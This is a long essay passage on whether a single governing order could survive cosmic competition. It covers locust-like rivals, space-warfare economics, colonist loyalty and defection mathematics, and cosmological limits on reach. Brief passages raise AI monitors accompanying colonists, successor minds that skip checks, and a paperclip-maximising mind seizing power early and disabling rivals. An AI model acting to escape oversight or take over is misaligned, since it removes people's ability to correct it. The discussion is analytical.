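A simple contest illustrates the difference. Suppose two powers each own half a galaxy and race for a second galaxy. Each wins a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If one power spends $a$ and the other $b$, the first ends up with

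$$\frac12-a+\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both powers want to keep as much as they can, each spends a quarter of a galaxy and finishes with three-quarters. Each would finish with a whole galaxy if they agreed to spend nothing and split the prize. But if the second power is a locust, it spends its entire half and won't negotiate. The first power's best reply is then to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59 in total, while the locust takes 71% of the prize.

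The outcome depends heavily on how much space is unclaimed. If there are two galaxies' worth or more, the first power does best to spend everything, as the locust does, and it wins half the space, as in Shulman's case. The locust gains its advantage towards the end of the race, when little unclaimed space is left and a power that cares about anything besides expansion starts to save.

Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be a handicap. A singleton might refuse to lie, have fragile biological humans to protect, or be unwilling to use the most effective strategy because it involves a great deal of suffering. Some agents might also gain an advantage by not stopping to think. A reader commenting on the talk adds that a race to launch probes early could hurt those who want to reflect first. On Sandberg's figures, though, a short delay does little harm if it improves the probes. Over a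 billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

Since no agreement will restrain a locust, Carlsmith's two remedies are to prevent such agents from existing or to stop them from growing powerful. These might include bans on creating them and limits on reproduction, space colonisation or weapons. He finds such measures frightening, because the powers needed to enforce them could also produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures "would require a good deal of" constraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, because he thinks it plausible enough that unlimited competition would turn out really badly that he doesn't want to risk it.

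In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith isn't certain that a world of locusts would be bad. Locusts that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also be more varied than a universe of paperclips. He admits too that locusts are a slightly unfair example, since he picks the worst of all possible rivals, and the process that actually produces rivals might never produce that one. But he thinks selection could also make ordinary agents somewhat more like locusts, as they come to value power for its own sake.

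A singleton with independent neighbours can ban locusts only inside its own borders, which seriously limits this remedy. When someone asked about alien locusts, Carlsmith answered that an order which had limited its own competitiveness would lose to a fully developed power-maximising civilisation, or get caught in an arms race with it. He guesses that no alien civilisation is within reach. If he is right, the dangerous neighbours would come from the singleton's own civilisation, and it could deal with them most easily before the first independent colony left.

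### Cheap defence and cheap attack

One reader of the talk, whose comment is unattributed in Carlsmith's transcript, doubted that locusts would burn much of the galaxy. The reader put the chance that space warfare is mostly defence-dominant at "perhaps like 80%", and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The reader seems to have assumed that nothing is lost if defence is easy and everything is lost if attack is easy. The first assumption is too optimistic, because good defences protect only the stars that somebody has already reached, and locusts could still reach the unclaimed ones first. The reader agreed that people would need serious safeguards if defence turned out to be hard, and until they knew whether it was.

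The argument that defence takes few resources rests mostly on distance. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers wars between mature civilisations that each control whole galaxies, though he warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong. He discusses lasers, projectiles near light speed and invasion fleets. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that fleets are at a disadvantage because they have to slow down on arrival. They can't count on friendly equipment there to help, so they must carry fuel for braking, and accelerating that fuel takes still more energy.

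Sandberg's formulas imply that a ship braking to a stop from 87% of light speed would need a starting mass 3.7 times that of its payload, even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light. With his figure for a fusion rocket, the ratio is about 64,000. The first settlers also had to brake, but they could arrive with a tiny probe and build everything else from local material. An invader would face defenders already making weapons from that material.

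Lasers give no warning, but nobody can correct a beam's course after firing it, so a target that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else when the beam arrives millions of years later. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, objects that he also ignores how far beams spread. At the distance of the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, an infrared beam from a mirror 1 kilometre wide would have spread to a width of nearly 400 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. If the objection is right, this kind of attack is even harder, unless the attacker can build a vastly larger mirror.

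A defender could also threaten to destroy whatever an invader came to take. Sandberg assumes for this reason that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, but he makes an exception for invaders who want something else. A locust might be one. If it only wants resources burnt, a defender who carried out the threat would be giving it what it wants. Even if it wants to do the burning itself, it might be glad to see a competitor destroyed.

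Janne Korhonen, featured in a Nautilus article, has argued that alien attacks are unlikely because neighbouring civilisations might see the aggression and join the war against the attacker. This additional deterrent would help a singleton among several cautious powers, but not one surrounded by locust-like expanders.

Defence may not take few resources. Readers who discussed Carlsmith's talk mention that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so a secure civilisation would have to do without them. An attacker might also be able to set off a chain reaction, for example by making stars explode. The commenter who favoured defence gives roughly a 40% chance that someone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, which could destroy everything in its path. The commenter doesn't count this as a failure of defence, since nobody gains resources from it, but it would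 still destroy the singleton. Armies at the border couldn't prevent this, so the singleton would need control over everyone able to trigger it.

The resources a singleton has left for other purposes depend on $k$, the units of resources an attacker must use to overcome each unit of defence. If a rival attacks only for gain, the singleton must ensure that taking each star uses more resources than the star provides, which requires about $1/k$ of the singleton's resources. If a rival with ten times its resources will use everything to destroy it, the singleton needs about $10/k$ of its resources for defence.

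| Attacker's cost per unit of defence ($k$) | Left over if the rival attacks only for gain | Left over if a rival ten times as rich spends everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing | The singleton falls |

These figures are only illustrative, and the last column assumes the singleton can use all its defences together. If the rival can attack one star at a time before help arrives, each star may need enough protection to face the whole fleet. When defence takes very few resources, a singleton can keep what it has and still use almost everything for other purposes. With a ratio of 10, it can live well beside rivals that weigh their losses against their gains, but not beside a much larger rival that ignores its losses.

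If attacking takes few resources, the two sides would probably also keep adding to their arsenals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such mutual defence is a waste, since the weapons cancel out and give neither side anything it values. Two ordinary powers might therefore agree to disarm, but Carlsmith's locusts would refuse because they are happy to build weapons.

If defending a galaxy takes few resources, its first settlers are likely to keep it. In a 2026 video, Robert Wiblin draws this conclusion from Millidge's analysis and argues that it makes humanity's near-term path unusually important for the distant future. A singleton would also have to make most of its sacrifices early, because any star it failed to claim during the race might belong to someone else permanently. It could be generous to its inhabitants once it had enough territory.

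### Values that help an order expand

An order's values may affect its ability to compete, because it is hard to build successors one can trust. The discussion so far has assumed that they don't, and that an order could adopt any strategy now and pursue its own aims later. The order faces the same pressure to skip checks on its successors as a planetary AI that expects visitors, except that its rivals are certain to exist. A rival that is content for *any* successor to hold power doesn't need those checks. Carlsmith mentions this advantage as one way strategy-stealing could fail.

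The loss could be far larger than Shulman's trillionth. The reckless colonists in the earlier example land once every 220 years. A singleton that expands the same way, but spends two more years at each stop checking its new probes, falls behind by just under 1%, or about 90 million light years over a journey of 10 billion. To stay within 10 light years of its rivals over that journey, it could spend no more than about seven seconds on checks at each stop.

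The problem nearly disappears with fewer stops. If each hop covers 100 million light years, there are 100 stops, and spending two years at each adds 200 years to a journey of billions of years. An order could also check its designs once, before the race, and then send out exact copies. So the argument would have little force in a race between finished designs, and is strongest while technology is still changing, when a competitor that refuses to adopt untested minds may fall behind.

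Rivals can't completely ignore whether their successors share their values either. A civilisation doesn't spread its values by producing many descendants who want something entirely different. Competition might therefore favour moderate faithfulness, enough that each generation somewhat resembles the last but less than a singleton would want. Over enough generations, even moderate drift could replace everything the founders cared about.

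Jim Buhler makes the related argument that expansion selects for certain values. Civilisations that want to spread will control more of space than those that don't, so anyone who met a large civilisation should expect its values to favour expansion. This could be true even if every civilisation could copy the fastest strategy, because many might not want to. For example, a civilisation whose members cared only about their own families and gardens would have little reason to send probes to other galaxies.

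A comment on Carlsmith's talk helps explain why people disagree about such claims. It distinguishes two things people call values. One is a set of habits by which something survives and spreads, such as an animal's instincts or a traditional culture. The other is a goal that may have nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. Selection acts on the first kind, but it acts on the second only if the goal changes how well its owner competes, and a patient owner may be able to hide the difference for billions of years.

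Buhler's thesis concerns which values will control most of space, and a singleton may not care about that. If it wants only a few hundred stars and defence takes few resources, it can let others expand past it and keep nearly everything it values. But if attack takes few resources, it would have to expand to supply its own defence, even if its people wanted no more stars, because its neighbours' fleets would grow with their territory.

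## A singleton spread over many stars

A singleton that holds a few hundred stars has to control its own settlements as well as its border. Distance makes this harder, because an independent power could arise at any settlement, and news of it would take years or even millennia to reach the capital.

### How long an answer takes

No signal can outrun light, so distance sets a minimum time for asking a question and getting an answer.

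| From Earth to | Signal arrives after | Answer returns after |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| A star 50 light years away | 50 years | 100 years |
| The centre of the Milky Way | 26,000 years | 52,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so sending a message from one edge to the other and getting a reply takes 200,000 years, or about two-thirds of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

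The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who defends space settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, thinks people should treat these scales separately. He calls delays of minutes or hours trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. Only delays of millennia or more worry him. The comparison with empires seems too favorable, since a Roman governor could usually hear from the capital within months.

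Suppose a settlement 50 light years away starts building warships. The capital sees this 50 years later and immediately sends a fleet at half the speed of light, which arrives 100 years after that. By then the rebels have had 150 years to prepare, and if their economy grew by 2% a year, it is about 20 times as large. If they lived 100,000 light years away, the same response would take 300,000 years.

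By the time the fleet arrives, the internal threat has become an external one. The settlement has its own industry and defences, and it may sit in the middle of the order's territory. If defence is easy in space, this helps the rebels too. Ćirković expects the defenders of a planetary system to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. So even an order that is safe from invasion might be unable to retake a star from rebels.

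When an answer takes 200,000 years, a central authority can't settle a dispute, approve an appointment or stop a mistake. It can still broadcast discoveries, warnings and laws, and it could make a law take effect everywhere at the same time by announcing it 100,000 years in advance. It could also send officials with the colonists. The central interpreter that Finnveden and colleagues proposed would then be replaced by one interpreter at each star, each deciding alone.

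Settlements at neighbouring stars could do some of the policing. A settlement 5 light years from the rebels would notice them after 5 years and could have ships there 10 years later, but its leaders would have to act without asking the capital. This arrangement looks more like Bostrom's example of a moral code that everybody follows and enforces than like a government.

### Colonists who want to obey

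In a long footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom asks how a singleton could enforce its laws over cosmic distances without falling apart over millions of years. He thinks this is "at root a technical problem" and proposes a solution with four parts:

1. Every coloniser the singleton sends out has a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws.
2. One of those laws tells colonisers to make sure that their offspring share this desire. The rule covers space probes as well as people.
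3. As technology improves, the law requires stricter checks on offspring, so that the probability of defection "asymptotically approaches zero".
4. The singleton can put off wide colonisation until it has the technology to keep itself stable.

With colonists like these, the delay matters much less, because they don't need orders or supervision to stay loyal. They could also differ in every way that the basic laws didn't cover. Bostrom admits that the proposal may seem technologically daunting, but replies that any galactic empire would have extremely advanced technology.

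Two settlements that both want to obey the law might still disagree about what it requires, such as whether a new kind of mind counts as offspring or whether a telescope counts as a weapon. If they lived on opposite sides of the galaxy, each could act on its own reading for 100,000 years before learning that the other had a different one. To avoid this, the basic laws would have to be few and very clear.

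### How fast the risk has to fall

Even if the chance of defection at each birth approaches zero, the order may be almost certain to face a defection eventually. Let $N_n$ be the number of new settlements in generation $n$, and $q_n$ the chance that any one of them defects. If defections are independent, the chance that none ever happens is

$$P=\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-q_n)^{N_n}$$

If every $q_n$ is below 1, this is greater than zero only if the expected number of defections over all time, $\sum N_n q_n$, is finite. Each settlement's chance of defecting must therefore fall faster than the number of settlements grows, and fast enough for the sum to converge.

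For example, suppose the first generation has 100 new settlements, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting, and the number of new settlements doubles every generation. The table gives the expected number of defections.

| Chance for each settlement | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Infinite |
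| Halves each time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Infinite |
| Falls to a quarter each time | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.02 |

If the chance stays the same, the order has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of getting through ten generations without a defection. If the chance halves each generation, it approaches zero, as Bostrom wants, but the order has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 generations without a defection and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 1,000. If the chance falls to a quarter each generation, the order has a 98% chance of never having a defection.

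Settlements can't double forever, because territory grows only polynomially. If the territory expands as a sphere, the number of new settlements grows roughly as $n^2$, so the chance for each has to fall faster than $1/n^3$. With the same starting figures and a chance that falls as $1/n^4$, the expected total is about 0.016. Older settlements also have to replace their people and machines, which adds births and makes the requirement stricter.

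Distance makes it harder to raise standards once colonists have left. If they start new settlements every 220 years, like the fast colonists in the earlier example, about 450 generations of settlements will pass while news of a better test crosses the galaxy. This is a good reason to perfect the tests before anyone leaves, as Bostrom suggests.

Verification may also stop improving if technology reaches a limit. Error correction would still remove random mistakes, but not a flaw that every copy shares. Defections would then no longer be independent, and the same unforeseen situation could lead thousands of loyal settlements to defect at once.

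The calculation counts any defection as a failure, but a rebellion by one settlement need not end the order. If neighbouring settlements can contain the rebels before they found a second settlement, the order loses very little. The danger from a defection depends mainly on how much harm one settlement can do to the others.

### Settlements that drift apart

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2018 paper that scattered settlements could do one another catastrophic harm, and that no government could prevent it. John Danaher sets out the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes thought that people without a state fight over scarce resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a power above them all, which he called a Leviathan, can keep the peace. Torres thinks the same would be true in space, and gives three reasons why nobody could build an interstellar Leviathan:

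- **Divergence.** Settlers would adapt to different places and redesign their own bodies, until they became separate species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world.
- **Distance.** Slow communication would make common institutions very hard to run, and failures of communication could cause suspicion.
- **Weapons.** Future weapons might be so destructive that threats of retaliation would no longer deter attacks.

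Torres considers whether peace could last without a Leviathan, as it often does between countries. Democracies tend not to fight each other, and neither do countries that trade with each other. But nobody could guarantee that distant settlements would be democracies or have anything to trade. Torres concludes that "the longer the delay, the better" for settling space, and writes in Nautilus that colonising the universe could make human extinction more likely.

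Torres and Bostrom disagree mainly about what colonists can pass on to their descendants. Torres expects the descendants to change in every respect, while Bostrom wants one desire to stay the same through all the other changes. If one desire can stay the same, settlers could become very different from one another and still obey the same law.

In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2020) also argues that colonies would endanger people rather than protect them. He reasons from geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory. According to *Not so dark skies*, a critical response in The Space Review, he concludes that people shouldn't settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries. *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review in Law & Liberty, reports that he lists six threats to human existence that expansion would make much more likely, including "malefic geopolitics",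 "restraint reversal" and "hierarchy enablement". He therefore seems to fear domination as well as disunity.

*Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* describes one of Deudney's examples, in which people on Earth couldn't stop a colony from building a dangerous AI because the colony would lie outside their sphere of influence. Deudney also suggests that alien civilisations may have expanded and destroyed themselves, or foreseen the danger and stayed at home. Either would explain why astronomers have found none.

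### Would distant neighbours fight?

Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely. Hobbes's trap arises only when resources are scarce and a rival is near enough to take them, and settlements that don't share resources or often communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also objects that Torres strings together possibilities that are each barely plausible, then calls for extreme caution because the result would be so bad. By that standard, he says, many everyday activities would require extreme caution too.

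Ćirković, whose paper is a direct reply to Torres, agrees that war between stars is unlikely. He cites the advantages of defence and adds that an attacker could more easily settle one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. He also doubts that anyone could build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would last tens or hundreds of millions of years.

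Ćirković's argument about motives is less convincing. He says that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives come from natural selection, so minds that are no longer biological should lose them. But selection can also favour machines that expand quickly, as with Hanson's colonists, and two peaceful species may still want the same star. Ćirković accepts that different goals and ideologies can cause conflict, but thinks Torres has to show that they would lead to war.

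Ćirković also argues that settling space isn't the real source of the diversity Torres fears. People who can redesign their minds will diverge on Earth as well, where their enemies are much closer. If diversity leads to war, then someone would have to suppress it everywhere, and he finds that conclusion repugnant. He blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. In a footnote he adds that much of this may apply to Bostrom's singleton too, and that all realistic singletons may turn out to be morally repugnant. Bostrom could answer that his singleton needn't impose a single culture. Even so, its colonists could never have children who were free to reject its laws.

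If Ćirković and Danaher are right about war, people might remain safe even if a singleton lost control of its settlements. The settlements would become independent, and each could defend itself. This is Assadi's case of local authorities that can ignore their competitors, on a much larger scale. The singleton would no longer exist, and any common control over evolution would end with it.

### When one settlement could end everything

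That safety disappears if a distant settlement can cause a disaster that no defence can stop. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts dangers by their reach. Some, such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, threaten one planet. Others, such as exploding stars, threaten a group of neighbouring stars, and a civilisation can survive them by spreading through the galaxy. Dangers in the last group spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so they could destroy a civilisation of any size. They include hostile self-copying machines, hostile superintelligence, alien attack and several speculative possibilities in physics, such as vacuum decay.

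Stone is not certain that any particular entry in this group is possible and would end a galactic civilisation, but thinks it extremely likely that at least one could. The list is also probably missing more than half of the real dangers, because people know so little about what future technology will allow.

The argument then depends on numbers. If each of $N$ independent settlements has a chance $p$ of causing such a disaster in a century, the chance that at least one does so within $T$ centuries is

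$$1-(1-p)^{NT}$$

With 100 million settlements and a one-in-a-billion chance per century for each, the total chance is about 10% in the first century and 50% after 700 years. Stone concludes that somebody will eventually cause a disaster. This follows only if the chance for each settlement stays fixed or falls too slowly, as in the first two rows of the defection table.

Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, finds the challenge serious. He thinks people might reduce the risk from one world to 1% a century fairly easily. With 100 billion settled systems, they would need to get it down to 0.00000000001% for each system to have the same total. He gives a simple model in which each planet has a chance $a$ per century of destroying its own civilisation and a chance $b$ of destroying everybody's. Survivors can resettle any planet that fails, so with $n$ planets the total risk is roughly

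$$R(n)\approx a^n+nb$$

when $nb$ is small. Ord sets $a$ at 10% and $b$ at one in a million. He calls these values arbitrary, but they give the following results.

| Planets | Risk of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The first few planets give nearly all the protection, and the risk is lowest at about six. If $b$ were a thousand times smaller, the safest number would rise only to nine. An order that wanted to spread over hundreds of millions of stars would therefore have to accept more than the minimum risk or make $b$ extraordinarily small.

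A singleton could help to make $b$ small. Ord suspects that the number of independent governments matters more than the number of people, because a well-run star system can stay safe despite a reckless citizen, but one reckless star system may endanger a whole galaxy. He has long expected humanity to want a common constitution for all its settlements, which would ban hostile acts, advanced weapons for use against other settlements, and improper seizures of territory. But he points out that settlements can agree about everything and still have accidents. The desire to obey that Bostrom describes would stop rebels, but it wouldn't prevent an honest mistake unless the law banned the dangerous work altogether.

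### Settlements that can't do much harm

One remedy is to keep most settlements incapable of causing such a disaster. Ord suggests that some might have no people and only collect energy for later. In others, people might live well with simple technology, or inside virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Limits on energy might also prevent disasters that take a whole star's output to trigger. But whoever enforced the limits would need more power than anyone else.

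If settlements do have dangerous powers, Stone thinks a government would need to travel with the colonists or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every route to disaster, see anyone who followed one, and be able to stop them. Stone remarks that these last abilities "basically describe God", and doubts that anything short of superintelligence could have them. Stone also worries that such a government sounds authoritarian and might trap people in terrible suffering.

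Finnveden, who also commented on the post, thinks settlement probably won't doom the future. He expects it to be slow and difficult enough that people will develop very capable AI first and have plenty of time to plan. For example, AI monitors could travel with colonists and stop them from doing anything forbidden. He thinks that even without coordination, an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile self-copying machines before they became too strong, and he puts the chance that attack beats defence in space below 50%. Vacuum decay worries him more. But Stone's 50% figure for vacuum decay draws on a survey question about whether it is possible in principle, and respondents to the same survey gave a much lower probability that anyone could cause it.

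Another reader argues that superintelligence will govern all settled matter long before there is an interstellar civilisation, so nobody inside that civilisation could start a disaster. Stone replies that the important date is earlier, when the first ship leaves that can found settlements which will found others, and that this could happen before superintelligence arrives. Good government at home also wouldn't protect anyone from a physical disaster started by aliens, since the disaster might arrive at the speed of light.

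### Leaving early or waiting

Early expansion protects a civilisation from disasters on one planet, while delay gives a singleton time to make sure its colonists will stay loyal. Which matters more depends on how dangerous it is to stay at home.

Natural disasters give little reason to leave Earth quickly. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact causing human extinction is about 1 in 100 million a year. At that rate, people who stayed on Earth and did nothing about asteroids would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding such an impact for a billion years, so he is right that they can't stay forever. But leaving 10,000 years later would add only a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Stone also notes that almost no disaster would leave Earth less habitable than Mars.

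Disasters that people cause are a much better reason to leave. If they have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation each century, as in Ord's example, a planet's civilisation has only a 35% chance of surviving a 1,000-year delay. David Thorstad argues that settling space probably wouldn't make extinction unlikely enough to support the usual case for concentrating on the distant future, but *Space settlement and the time of perils* criticises this claim.

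A planetary singleton has less reason than a divided planet to settle other stars early, because it already has most of these dangers under control. The divided planet needs a refuge sooner, but its colonies would be less likely to be united, because the colonists would probably take their conflicts with them and nobody could make them all have the desire to obey that Bostrom describes.

A singleton could settle the Solar System first and wait before going further. Six worlds would give most of the protection in Ord's model, and radio signals from the capital could reach all of them within hours. Some threats would remain, such as a collision between the Solar System and an old neutron star or black hole, which Ćirković calls possible but highly improbable. A colony on Mars could also rebel, but the capital would hear about it within minutes and could send ships within months or years.

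Waiting is risky if anyone else is expanding. Ćirković objects to Torres that if humanity stays at home, another species may fill the galaxy with its own values. A singleton that waits also has to keep its own people from leaving. Stone thinks one mission able to spread from star to star would almost inevitably lead to a galactic civilisation. When Stone wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first crewed interstellar mission was 2248, though probes could leave sooner.

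An early escape might not be permanent. A ship that travels at 1% of light speed takes 420 years to reach the nearest star. If the singleton sends a ship at half light speed 200 years later, it arrives more than 200 years before the first one. Stone thinks the settlers would probably accept an invitation to join the wider order, but admits to disliking this approach. If the settlers refused, they might be able to defend themselves. If the escaped ship travelled at 90% of light speed, the singleton could overtake it on such a short journey only if it sent its own ship within about six months.

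## A singleton that occupies everything it can reach

A singleton that had settled all the space it could reach would have no neighbours within reach, and its rebels would have nowhere to flee. It would still occupy only a small part of the universe, and most of its settlements could never reply to the capital.

### Three meanings of "the whole universe"

People use "everything it can reach" for at least three regions of very different sizes. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates two of them using the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Distances are given as of today and exclude later expansion.

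| Region | Radius | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe: everything that could have sent a signal to Earth by now | 46.4 billion light years | About 400 billion |
| Affectable universe: everything that light leaving Earth today could ever reach | 16.5 billion light years | About 20 billion |
| All that exists | Unknown, perhaps infinite | Unknown |

The radii of the observable and affectable regions add up to 62.9 billion light years, the furthest that light can travel between the Big Bang and the end of time. Light that set out at the Big Bang and is passing Earth now has travelled 46.4 billion light years and can travel another 16.5 billion. The observable region therefore grows over time while the affectable region shrinks. Humanity can now affect less than 5% of the galaxies it can observe.

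The third region is much larger than the other two. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a finding, with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and its author knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe is infinite and that every history with a non-zero probability happens in infinitely many places. If they are right and a universe-wide singleton is possible, infinitely many exist, and each fills only a vanishing fraction of the whole.

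Any order could therefore fill at most the affectable universe, and it would fill less with slower ships. A fleet that sustained a tenth of the speed of light could travel only a tenth as far, and so reach only a thousandth as many galaxies.

### What it would take to fill it

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation like ours could start settling every galaxy within range using a few hours of the sun's output. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, such as self-reproduction, and to automate any task. Their plan has four steps:

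1. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and solar collectors around the sun. Each new collector powers more digging, so the job takes only about 31 years.
2. Fixed launchers fire probes directly at distant galaxies. The probes carry fuel only for braking.
3. Each probe delivers a "replicator", a machine that can copy itself from the material of an asteroid.
4. The replicator's descendants build their own collectors and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

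The whole process needs only two or three generations of replicators, whereas Hanson's model of the frontier involves a long chain of short hops. The paper assumes a 30-gram replicator and compares three kinds of braking rocket.

| Braking rocket | Speed at launch | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within range | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
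| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fastest probes are in the most danger from dust, so the plan sends 40 of them to each galaxy and two of each slower kind.

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. The figure is based partly on a comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure. With a replicator of 500 tonnes, about 17 million times as heavy, the launches would require as much energy as the sun puts out in about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very little for a project that lasts billions of years.

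Speed matters more, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light years from home, a quarter of the way to the edge of the affectable universe, so an order that relied on such probes would fill only about 1.5% of that universe. Even after the order had filled everything within its own reach, a civilisation with faster ships could still reach it from outside.

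A singleton with no rivals wouldn't need to hurry. According to Ord, about three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one in 5 billion of those within reach. A delay of 10 million years would lose about 0.2% of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. A singleton could therefore spend far longer than recorded history ensuring its colonists' loyalty before expanding, and still reach almost all the same galaxies.

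### Neighbours beyond the limit

Even an order that fills the affectable universe may have neighbours at its edge. Suppose another civilisation starts expanding today, 24 billion light years away. Neither civilisation can reach the other's home, but both can reach a galaxy halfway between them. If they travel at the same speed, their ships will arrive there at the same time.

Ord calculates how far away another civilisation must be for humanity's descendants never to meet it. A civilisation that sets out now could meet them if it is within 33 billion light years, twice the radius of the affectable universe. One that started soon after the Big Bang could have reached much further. To be certain of never meeting anyone, humanity would have to be alone within 79.4 billion light years, far beyond what telescopes can see today.

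Such neighbours might also arrive without warning. Ord points out that an expanding civilisation could delay any activity visible from a distance until light from that activity could no longer reach anyone outside the civilisation's final territory. A patient civilisation might lose little by waiting, and two vast civilisations could remain invisible to each other until their territories met.

These limits depend on the standard model's account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If the acceleration doesn't continue, there may be no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation can reach. But Ord's analysis suggests that a universe-wide singleton would then be impossible. In a large enough universe, other civilisations arise somewhere however rare they are, and with no horizon between them, an expanding singleton would eventually meet others in every direction.

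### Why one order becomes many

If a singleton occupied everything it could reach, no one at home would ever learn what happened in seven-eighths of the territory, even if the ships left today and traveled at nearly the speed of light. A ship that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never return or send a message home, because space expands too much during the trip. Only an eighth of the volume lies within that distance.

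Messages from the capital also stop reaching distant settlements. A ship bound for a galaxy 16 billion light years away would take about 60 billion years to arrive, but only messages sent from Earth within roughly the next 500 million years could ever reach that galaxy. When the settlers landed, the last instructions they would ever get from Earth would already be tens of billions of years old.

In about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to cross from the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies that gravity binds to it) to the nearest neighbouring group. Ord expects other groups and clusters to become isolated at around the same time. If the Local Group were typical, 20 billion galaxies would be split into roughly 360 million isolated groups.

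Each piece could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and even a universe-wide one, since it would occupy everything it could still reach. But no single agency would make decisions for all of them. They would share only what they had brought with them or agreed on before they separated.

The order would therefore have to settle its common rules early. Similarly, a speaker in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, says that humans all live on or just above one planet now but will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they may want to work out beforehand what should be true for all their descendants. Ord is a little less strict about the deadline, because nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before they lost contact, and so could still correct misunderstandings.

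Ord calls the time before the separation the "era of connection" and the time after it the "era of isolation". During the era of connection, the order needs rules about how settlements treat their neighbours, because a war or a dangerous ideology in one place can spread to others. During the era of isolation, nothing can spread between groups, and Ord suggests that each might safely have much more liberty.

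The rules about how a group treats its own inhabitants matter most in the era of isolation, because most of those inhabitants are likely to live then. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and computers may run much more efficiently once the universe is colder. But nobody outside the group can check whether it still follows these rules. If its rulers were cruel when contact ended, outsiders could not help their victims.

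### What a sole power still has to struggle against

The main benefit claimed for a universe-wide singleton is that it does not have to spend resources on competition. A planetary singleton is free from competition only until outsiders arrive, but one that has filled its surroundings might remain free from it permanently, except at the edge, where it may have neighbours.

It can also wait to use its fuel. The energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, according to Ord, the background temperature will be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing. A power with rivals could hardly leave its fuel unused for that long. But Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and notes that Charles Bennett,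 Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting would help.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from 2026, disputes the idea that a sole power can relax. It mainly argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The author accepts that a highly intelligent mind devoted to making paperclips could exist. But such a mind must keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, and resist improvements that might alter its aims. The author expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence and power more directly.

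The author argues that even a singleton with no rivals stays under pressure to become more intelligent. It still has to watch for new developments, manage its territory, repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats that it can't fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. This is a reply to what the author calls the strongest argument on the other side, that a mind with a stupid goal needs to win only once. If it took over early and disabled everyone else, there would be no rivals left to beat it.

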